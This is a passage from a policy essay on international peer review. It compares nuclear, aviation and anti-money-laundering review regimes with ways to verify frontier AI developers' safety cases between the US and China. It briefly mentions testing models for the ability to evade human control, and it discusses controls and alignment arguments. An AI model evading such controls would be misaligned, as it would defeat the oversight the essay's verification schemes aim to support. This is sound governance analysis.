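The second review was much harder to dismiss. After Fukushima, the European Union had tested its nuclear plants against extreme events, and Belarus volunteered for the same "stress test". The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) used the specifications it had written for EU plants, so Belarus could not choose which modules the review covered. A team of 17 experts visited in March 2018, with observers from the IAEA, Russia and Iran. ENSREG published the team's conclusions, along with Belarus's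 own report and answers to the team's questions.

*Review finds Belarus NPP complies with EU stress tests*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that the review's conclusions were "overall positive". Demčenko read the same document and told The Lithuania Tribune that its recommendations revealed numerous serious shortcomings in the design. A report that contains both praise and a list of things to fix can support either reading.

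ENSREG also followed up with 93 written questions to Belarus in July 2020 and site visits in early 2021 and again that August and September. By then, Belarus had carried out 17 of the 22 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant*.

But the reviewers could not make Belarus delay commercial operation. In June 2021 the European Commission called it regrettable that Belarus had decided to start without addressing all the recommendations, according to PrimePress' *Gosatomnadzor to publish up-to-date information on implementing national action plan*. The European reviewers also warned, in a passage quoted by Emerging Europe, that a stress test "should not be used to justify or authorise the safe operation" of a plant.

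Lithuania has not softened its position. In a note in the Council of the EU's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), it asked for the plant to stop operating until someone had independently verified that Belarus had dealt with every outstanding safety issue. It added that Belarus had not answered questions VATESI sent in May 2025. Two months later, in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Republic of Lithuania at the Eleventh Review Conference* (2026), Lithuania was still complaining about the modules left out in 2017.

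Probably no report would have satisfied Lithuania, which considers any nuclear plant so close to Vilnius an unacceptable risk and calls Belarus Russia's accomplice in the war against Ukraine. But Lithuania does not oppose peer review in general, since it hosted an IAEA review of its own regulator in May 2026. Any neighbour could reasonably make its complaints about scope, unanswered questions and unfinished repairs.

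The European review was the more informative of the two because Belarus controlled less of it. Some of the information it gave Lithuania was unfavorable, and the Lithuanians used that part.

### Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has kept a small team of experts at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine since September 2022. This isn't a peer review in the usual sense, because Ukraine wants the experts there but Russia controls which parts of the plant they can enter.

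In early July 2023 Ukraine said that Russian forces had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The IAEA asked to inspect the roofs. Its experts got onto them on 3 August and found no explosives. The inspection was decent evidence about the roofs in August but very weak evidence about early July, because anyone who had put explosives there would have had about a month to remove them.

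Other governments have believed the team's unfavourable findings more readily than its reassuring ones. That same July, the experts reported seeing mines between the plant's inner and outer fences. Lithuania, which rejects nearly everything Russia says about the plant, told the 2026 conference that the IAEA had documented the plant's militarisation. When a team depends on the occupier for access and still reports something the occupier doesn't want known, other governments have good reason to believe it.

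A permanent team is better than a visit because the host cannot schedule it for a quiet period. Experts who live at a plant notice when it loses outside power, as Zaporizhzhia repeatedly has. But the IAEA still cannot make the Russians occupying Zaporizhzhia give its experts prompt access, and its presence over four years has not led them to leave.

### The case for inviting reviewers anyway

Invited reviews can be useful even when they are poor evidence, because they build contacts between people who may need each other in an emergency and get both sides used to the same standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case for AI, suggesting that the United States and China share what they know about new threats and about testing models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. They could do this through official talks and, for less sensitive subjects, meetings between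 non-government experts.

Peer review could reduce the danger directly. If a Chinese developer learns a better safety test from an American developer, its models may become safer whether or not anyone in Washington feels reassured.

A refusal may also be informative. If 80 per cent of sound developers would invite reviewers but only 40 per cent of unsound ones would, a refusal lowers the rival's confidence that the developer is sound from 70 to about 44 per cent. An invitation raises it to about 82 per cent before the reviewers arrive.

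A refusal is strong evidence that a developer is unsound only if sound developers have little reason to refuse. If their government worries about spies and lets only 40 per cent of sound developers and 30 per cent of unsound ones invite reviewers, a refusal lowers a rival's confidence that a developer is sound only from 70 to 67 per cent. The United States and China are probably closer to this case than to one where sound developers rarely refuse. Each could refuse on national security grounds, and the other would find the excuse believable because it would use the same one.

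WANO, which began as a link between Cold War rivals, is the best example of peer review across a political divide. It now covers 460 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*. The war in Ukraine has tested WANO's claim that safety has no borders.

On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, WANO's board moved all the plants run by the Ukrainian operator Energoatom from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre, according to Interfax (*World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The Chornobyl plant made the same move in July (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022).

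The war was not the only reason. Energoatom had signed an agreement in October 2019 for the Paris centre to handle all its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. Relations had not broken down completely before that, since the Paris and Moscow centres had jointly reviewed Ukraine's Rovno plant in 2017, the first joint review by two WANO centres.

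The Moscow centre is still active. In April 2026 it held a three-day meeting at Russia's Novovoronezh plant with people from plants in India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). The meeting covered an uncontroversial subject, how to keep repair documents up to date.

WANO has kept Russian and Ukrainian operators in one organisation through more than four years of war. This suggests that technical contacts between American and Chinese AI developers could survive a year of bad political relations. But Ukraine's plants now belong to a different WANO centre from Russia's, and WANO's reports on Russian plants go to the Russian operator, so a worried Ukrainian official cannot read them.

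### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials have only started talking about AI. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The presidents' summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that 12 days before Bessent's statement, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless.

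Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. That seems right, because a government has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident. But it does have reason to keep quiet about a real one, so receiving no notifications would do little to reassure the other side. The system also works only if someone answers the call. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

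Restraint is more demanding than notification. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that holding back is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a safety pact could still work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Each side already doubts the other's assurances. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, complains that when an American company certifies a model as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether the company assessed it alone. The standards also come mostly from American institutions. In the terms used above, Dong suspects that even an unsound American developer would get a clean report. American officials presumably think the same of reports on Chinese developers.

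Even rivals within one country find mutual review awkward. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes both Chinese and Western scholars, examine what the two governments could check. They first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

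The first step is useful because a specific claim tests a developer better than a vague one. Almost any developer could get a friendly team to endorse the claim "This company takes safety seriously." A careless developer is much more likely to fail on a claim that is either true or false, such as "The company finished its hacking tests on this model before staff began using it."

Invited review is a form of oversight, in which people examine records and ask questions. Assurance could also come from proof, such as a calculation by the developer that lets an outsider confirm a result without seeing the underlying data, or from infrastructure, such as monitoring equipment built into data centres. Oversight is the easiest of the three to start because interviews and document checks need no new technology, but it is also the most vulnerable to the host controlling what reviewers see.

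Shih and colleagues are cautious about all three, writing that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also want both countries to trust the research itself, which is sensible because neither would accept a monitoring device that the other had designed alone.

Choosing reviewers would be a problem too. Rivals have mostly wanted to do their own checking. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 ways of verifying compliance under 31 arms-control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties checked each other directly in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53 per cent of cases and otherwise used a treaty body or another outside organisation.

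The IAEA picks the team for an OSART mission. Rivals who follow arms-control practice would instead want their own people on the team, and the host would then be less willing to invite a review.

Even access to a data centre may not help a reviewer much. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. A reviewer at the Borssele nuclear plant could see an open fire door, but the racks of machines in a data centre look the same whether they are testing a model's safety or training its successor.

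### Was the safety case followed?

A rival would want reviewers to examine the developer's safety case. The reviewers could read it, question the engineers and point out weak reasoning. The rival would also want to know whether the developer did what the safety case describes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives several reasons why a developer might not follow its safety case. Doing so could be technically difficult, or it could be too expensive, since it may require many experiments and constant monitoring. It could also rule out profitable work. For example, if the case covers only the use of a model in AI research, the developer would not be allowed to use the same model to run a drug company.

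They also describe four kinds of argument that a safety case may rely on. For each kind, a visitor limited to documents and interviews would learn much less than a rival needs to know.

| Argument in the safety case | What an invited reviewer could see | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe | A report of the test results | Repeating the tests on the model the developer actually uses |
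| Controls would stop it from causing one | The written rules and the incident log | Confirming that the controls run on every copy |
| The model is able to cause one but behaves well | Training plans and interviews | Checking how the developer trained it, and a reliable test of alignment, which nobody has yet |
| Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers' conclusions | Evidence that the advisers are themselves trustworthy |

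Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier check the training by re-running parts of it and comparing the results with what the developer declared. This would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". To let inspectors check the controls, the developer could keep the model's weights in a few secure places, where inspectors could confirm that the filters were running. The verifier would still need to know that no other project was ignoring the safety case.

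Special hardware could let an outsider run agreed tests without seeing the model. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this approach, and a Lawfare article argues that companies could use it at scale today. The approach may well be good enough between a company and a friendly government, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, the kind of opponent the United States and China would worry about.

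If the hardware is not ready, they conclude, people would have to do more of the checking, for example by having international inspectors read the developer's code. The code may reveal how the developer gets more ability out of the same number of chips, which a competitor would like to know. OSART reviewers, by contrast, read procedures and watch people work, and no government loses a technological lead from what they learn.

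AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing that inspectors get read-only access to a company's internal logs and messages, use AI to search them for violations, and question employees on site. That might catch most careless developers, and the article is probably right that it would be technically simple. But nuclear operators were willing to let reviewers in because the reviews were soft, and these inspections would be far more intrusive.

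A developer could in principle invite inspectors to read its code. But it could also withdraw the invitation when the code no longer matched the safety case, which is when a rival would most need to look. Its government would also be unlikely to let Chinese or American inspectors study its best models without a written agreement giving its own inspectors the same access in return.

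## Compulsory reviews that stop short of safeguards

In aviation, finance and European nuclear safety, governments have agreed to reviews that fall between reviews by invitation and full safeguards. Governments cannot simply decline these reviews, but the reviewers have no power to close anything.

### Auditing the aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for international flights. Each state licenses its own airlines, pilots and aircraft, so a country that lets a foreign plane land relies on another government's supervision. By 1992 ICAO's members were worried that some states were struggling with this supervision, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

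ICAO began its assessments in 1996 with states that volunteered. It completed 67 within two years and found weak supervision around the world, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits, and in 1998 ICAO's Assembly approved them for all 185 members. Warwick, a journalist who covered the Assembly, described the audits as the agency's first "enforcement" powers.

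Every state had to sign the same memorandum without changes. ICAO applied the same criteria to all of them and paid for the audits from its regular budget, so no government could complain of being singled out. The voluntary phase also helped by showing that the problem was real.

Pressure also came from outside ICAO. Since the early 1990s the United States had been assessing foreign aviation regulators on its own, and airlines from a country that failed could not add flights to American cities. Many governments probably preferred an audit by an agency they belonged to.

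ICAO made the results public gradually. At first only the assessed state saw them. From 1999 the other members received a summary, and a few years later the full report. ICAO then pressured states that had not signed up to the audits by announcing that it would name them on its website, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO to publish non-members of global aviation safety check*. By mid-2008 every member had agreed to post its results, though a one-page chart was enough, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

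The worst result is a "significant safety concern". It means that a state is letting an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum requirements, which ICAO considers an immediate risk to international aviation. If the state does not deal with the concern quickly, ICAO publishes a red flag.

ICAO issued a significant safety concern against Thailand in 2015. Thailand had reportedly met only 21 of the 100 criteria in an audit that January, and ICAO gave it 90 days to submit a corrective plan, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO rejected the first draft. The audit worked because other governments acted on it. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating later that year. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the safety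 concern in 2017.

ICAO flagged Russia's oversight of its commercial fleet in 2022, as Aviation Week's *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia's Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet* reports. This shows that a major power can get a bad result, but the flag had little added effect because Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines.

By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* puts the average score at about 69 per cent. The score measures how much of the required supervision a state has in place, not how safe its airlines are. Flying has become much safer since 1999, but aircraft and pilot training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed.

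### A list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other governments assess whether a country has the necessary laws and institutions and whether they work, and FATF publishes the report. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) explains that regional bodies evaluate their own members in the same way, which extends the system to countries outside FATF.

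A country that does badly enough to enter FATF's review process has a year to fix the problems. If it does not, FATF may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF keeps a separate black list for the most serious cases. Countries on the grey list face no official sanctions, according to U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), but the listing can damage their economies and reputations.

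The damage from being listed comes mostly from foreign banks. A bank that handles payments for customers in a listed country may ask for more paperwork, charge more or end the relationship, because its own regulator might punish it for a mistake. The working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* describes how such reactions raise the cost of moving money across borders. FATF therefore doesn't need governments to agree on a penalty each time it lists a country.

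States accepted this system under unequal conditions. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other jurisdictions created FATF and agreed to evaluate one another, but countries outside it had much less choice. FATF's first blacklist began with 16 jurisdictions, chosen after a four-month review, and gained eight more the following year. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) reports that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process, and that members suspended it after removing the last names in 2006. The lists that replaced the blacklist drew on mutual evaluations, which members must also undergo.

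The evidence of effect is better for grey-listing than for aviation, though it addresses a narrower question. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that grey-listing causes a large and statistically significant fall in the money flowing into a country. This shows that listing harms a country financially, but not that it reduces money laundering. The effect is also difficult to measure because, as *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* points out, banks may react during the evaluation, before the listing. U4 also credits grey-listing with successful reforms, but Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the response to the first blacklist as a mixture of compliance, partial compliance and continued non-compliance.

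FATF has been more cautious with powerful countries, although it has grey-listed South Africa and Turkey, both members of the G20 group of large economies. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but FATF did not list the country. It had good reasons not to, since the United States had done well on other points. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list Russia either.

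### Europe's binding directive

Of the three, the European Union's nuclear safety directive deals most directly with reactors. A first attempt at binding rules failed in 2003 because several governments wanted to keep safety under national control. The EU adopted a weaker directive in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014, after Fukushima and the stress tests that followed. The directive was easier to accept because it leaves licensing to national regulators. Governments could also adopt it by qualified majority, so no single country could block it, whereas one country can block a decision under the Convention on Nuclear Safety's consensus rule.

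Besides the review of each country's regulatory system every ten years, the directive requires a "topical peer review" at least every six years. The countries agree on one technical topic, and each assesses its own reactors on that topic. Experts from the other countries then question the assessments while the European Commission observes. The countries must publish the main results and take appropriate follow-up measures.

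The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, covered how operators manage ageing equipment. It found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at power plants, but found that they did so less systematically at research reactors. If reviews had been by invitation only, a country might never have offered its research reactors for inspection. The second review, which began in 2023, covered fire protection.

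If a country refuses to take part, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. Taking a country to court for ignoring advice is much harder, because what counts as "appropriate" follow-up is a matter of judgement. Nobody has shown that the reviews have prevented an accident, and serious reactor accidents are so rare that finding out would take decades.

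### Why states accepted compulsion

| | ICAO audit | FATF evaluation | EU topical review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under a standard memorandum | Yes, for members of FATF and its regional bodies | Yes, under EU law |
| Who reviews? | ICAO's auditors | Experts from other governments, with FATF staff | Experts from other member countries |
| Is the result public? | Yes, sometimes only as a chart | Yes | Yes, the main findings |
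| What follows failure? | A red flag, and perhaps flight restrictions by other states | A public list, and cautious banks | A plan for repairs, or a court case for breaking the directive |

The United States and Russia both opposed a binding amendment on reactor safety in 2015, yet both accept compulsory audits of how they supervise aviation. The difference is probably due to what other countries can withhold. International flights need permission to land abroad, and banks need foreign banks to make international payments, so a country that refuses review can lose access to something valuable. Reactors don't need to enter other countries, so other countries lack this leverage over reactor safety.

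AI falls in between, because a developer that sells its model abroad needs access to foreign customers, but one that uses a model only to speed up its own research does not. Foreign governments have less to withhold from the second developer, though its model may be more worrying.

ICAO and FATF also mainly examine how a state supervises companies, not the companies themselves. This is practical when there are thousands of airlines or banks, and governments find it less intrusive. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so reviewers could visit all of them. In the United States they would need to, because the country has no AI equivalent of the NRC and therefore little federal supervision to review.

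### Three designs for AI

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a treaty that would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, including military models. National AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and safety management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

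This goes well beyond ICAO, which can't ground a plane. The weak point is who does the testing. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from developers in their own country, so they would have to recognise one another's results. The United States would then be relying on a Chinese institute's judgement of a Chinese model, which would give it little more assurance than it has today. Private audits of safety management are less of a problem, because they should reveal fewer secrets and the treaty could require auditors from third countries.

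States also need a reason to join the treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. Under one proposal they review, an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would create pressure similar to what airlines and banks already face.

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit some kinds of limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Such limits are important for any compulsory scheme, because a state that cannot refuse a review will want to know exactly what would count as failing it.

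Britain's proposal is the least detailed of the three, but it has government backing. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants the G20 to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

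The announcement does not specify who would choose the experts or whether a developer could refuse them. The compact could resemble either an OSART mission or an ICAO audit, depending on those two terms.

The stronger version will be difficult to get through the G20. In September all its members, including China and Russia, backed a light-touch American framework for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The same week, an account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. The framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, although large differences over safety remain, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). An ICAO-style scheme could still fit that preference, since each country would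 keep its own regulators and the reviewers would only check their work, but it would need a body to send the reviewers.

### Building a compulsory review step by step

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared inspection regimes in 33 treaties and expects a future multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of them. One possible hybrid takes an ordinary invited review of a developer's safety management and adds five obligations.

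The table below reuses the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, in which a rival starts 70 per cent confident that a developer is sound. At first the host picks the date, turns down the strictest reviewers and publishes only the best of three reports. Each row keeps the additions from the rows above it.

| Addition | Rival's confidence after a clean report | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
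| None | 73% | Very little |
| Mandatory schedule | 78% | The choice of a quiet moment |
| Reviewers the host cannot veto | 83% | The power to keep out a suspected spy |
| A published summary of every review | 92% | The power to bury a bad result |
| Follow-up visit after a year | 96% a year later, instead of 83% | Freedom to ignore the advice quietly |
| Consequence for refusal | No change, but refusing becomes costly | A cheap way out |

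Reviews must be frequent as well as compulsory. Suppose a lead in AI becomes hard to reverse after six months, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the careless developers they review. If a developer becomes careless at a random moment, a review every two years has only a 20 per cent chance of exposing it in time. A yearly review has a 40 per cent chance, and a six-monthly one has an 80 per cent chance. In the earlier example of a race, checks deterred cheating only when the chance of being caught was above 40 per cent.

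A state that knows the timetable could also start lowering its safety standards the day after the reviewers leave, so even a yearly review would come too late. From 2005 to 2010, ICAO audited each state about once in six years. An AI scheme would need visits roughly every six months, or some unannounced visits. Governments would find that much harder to accept than ICAO's timetable, especially when relations were bad.

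**Reviewers the host cannot veto.** Even nuclear safeguards let a state object to a particular inspector, so a total ban on objections is probably unrealistic. The two sides could agree on a pool of reviewers, and each could strike out a few names once a year. They would then draw the team for each visit at random from the remaining names. If every team included some of the rival's own experts, the rival would not have to rely on strangers, but the host's security services would object to this part most.

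**A published summary** adds the most confidence for a single visit, and it could be short. For each of a dozen specific promises, such as finishing the hacking tests before staff use a model, it would state whether the developer had kept the promise, had broken it, or whether the reviewers could not tell. The third answer is borrowed from safeguards, where a state can face consequences even if nobody proves that it diverted nuclear material.

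The reviewers should keep details of security weaknesses out of the summary. ICAO does this with its aviation security audits, releasing only an indication of how far a state has put the required system in place, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. Staff may still speak less freely if they expect any publicity, and the table does not include this effect.

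**Follow-up visit.** ICAO's follow-up missions checked whether states had carried out their plans for improvement. Hosts would probably accept this addition most readily, because a host that has already admitted a team has little more to hide from it. The table is based, as before, on the assumption that one in ten sound developers becomes careless within a year. A second clean report raises confidence in a developer by more than that possibility lowers it.

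**Consequence for refusal.** In the earlier example, a refusal on national security grounds lowered the rival's confidence only from 70 to 67 per cent. If a penalty for refusing meant that only 5 per cent of sound developers refused, compared with 30 per cent of unsound ones, a refusal would lower the rival's confidence to 28 per cent.

The penalty for refusing a review could start with publishing the refusal, as ICAO threatened to do. Publicity alone might not move the United States or China, since each could blame the other. Third countries have more leverage. The 21 governments that called for control of frontier AI in September could agree to buy AI services only from developers that accept reviews, much as Japan and South Korea acted on Thailand's audit. They could do this without a Security Council vote, but they would risk American or Chinese retaliation and might lose access to the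 best models.

The United States and China might therefore accept the first four additions and reject the fifth. Either could still withdraw with little penalty, but only publicly and on a known date. Even with all five, the reviewers would see only declared developers and would depend largely on the host's own records. The table is based on the assumption that nobody hides a site or falsifies the figures. Catching a state that did either would require a different kind of inspector.
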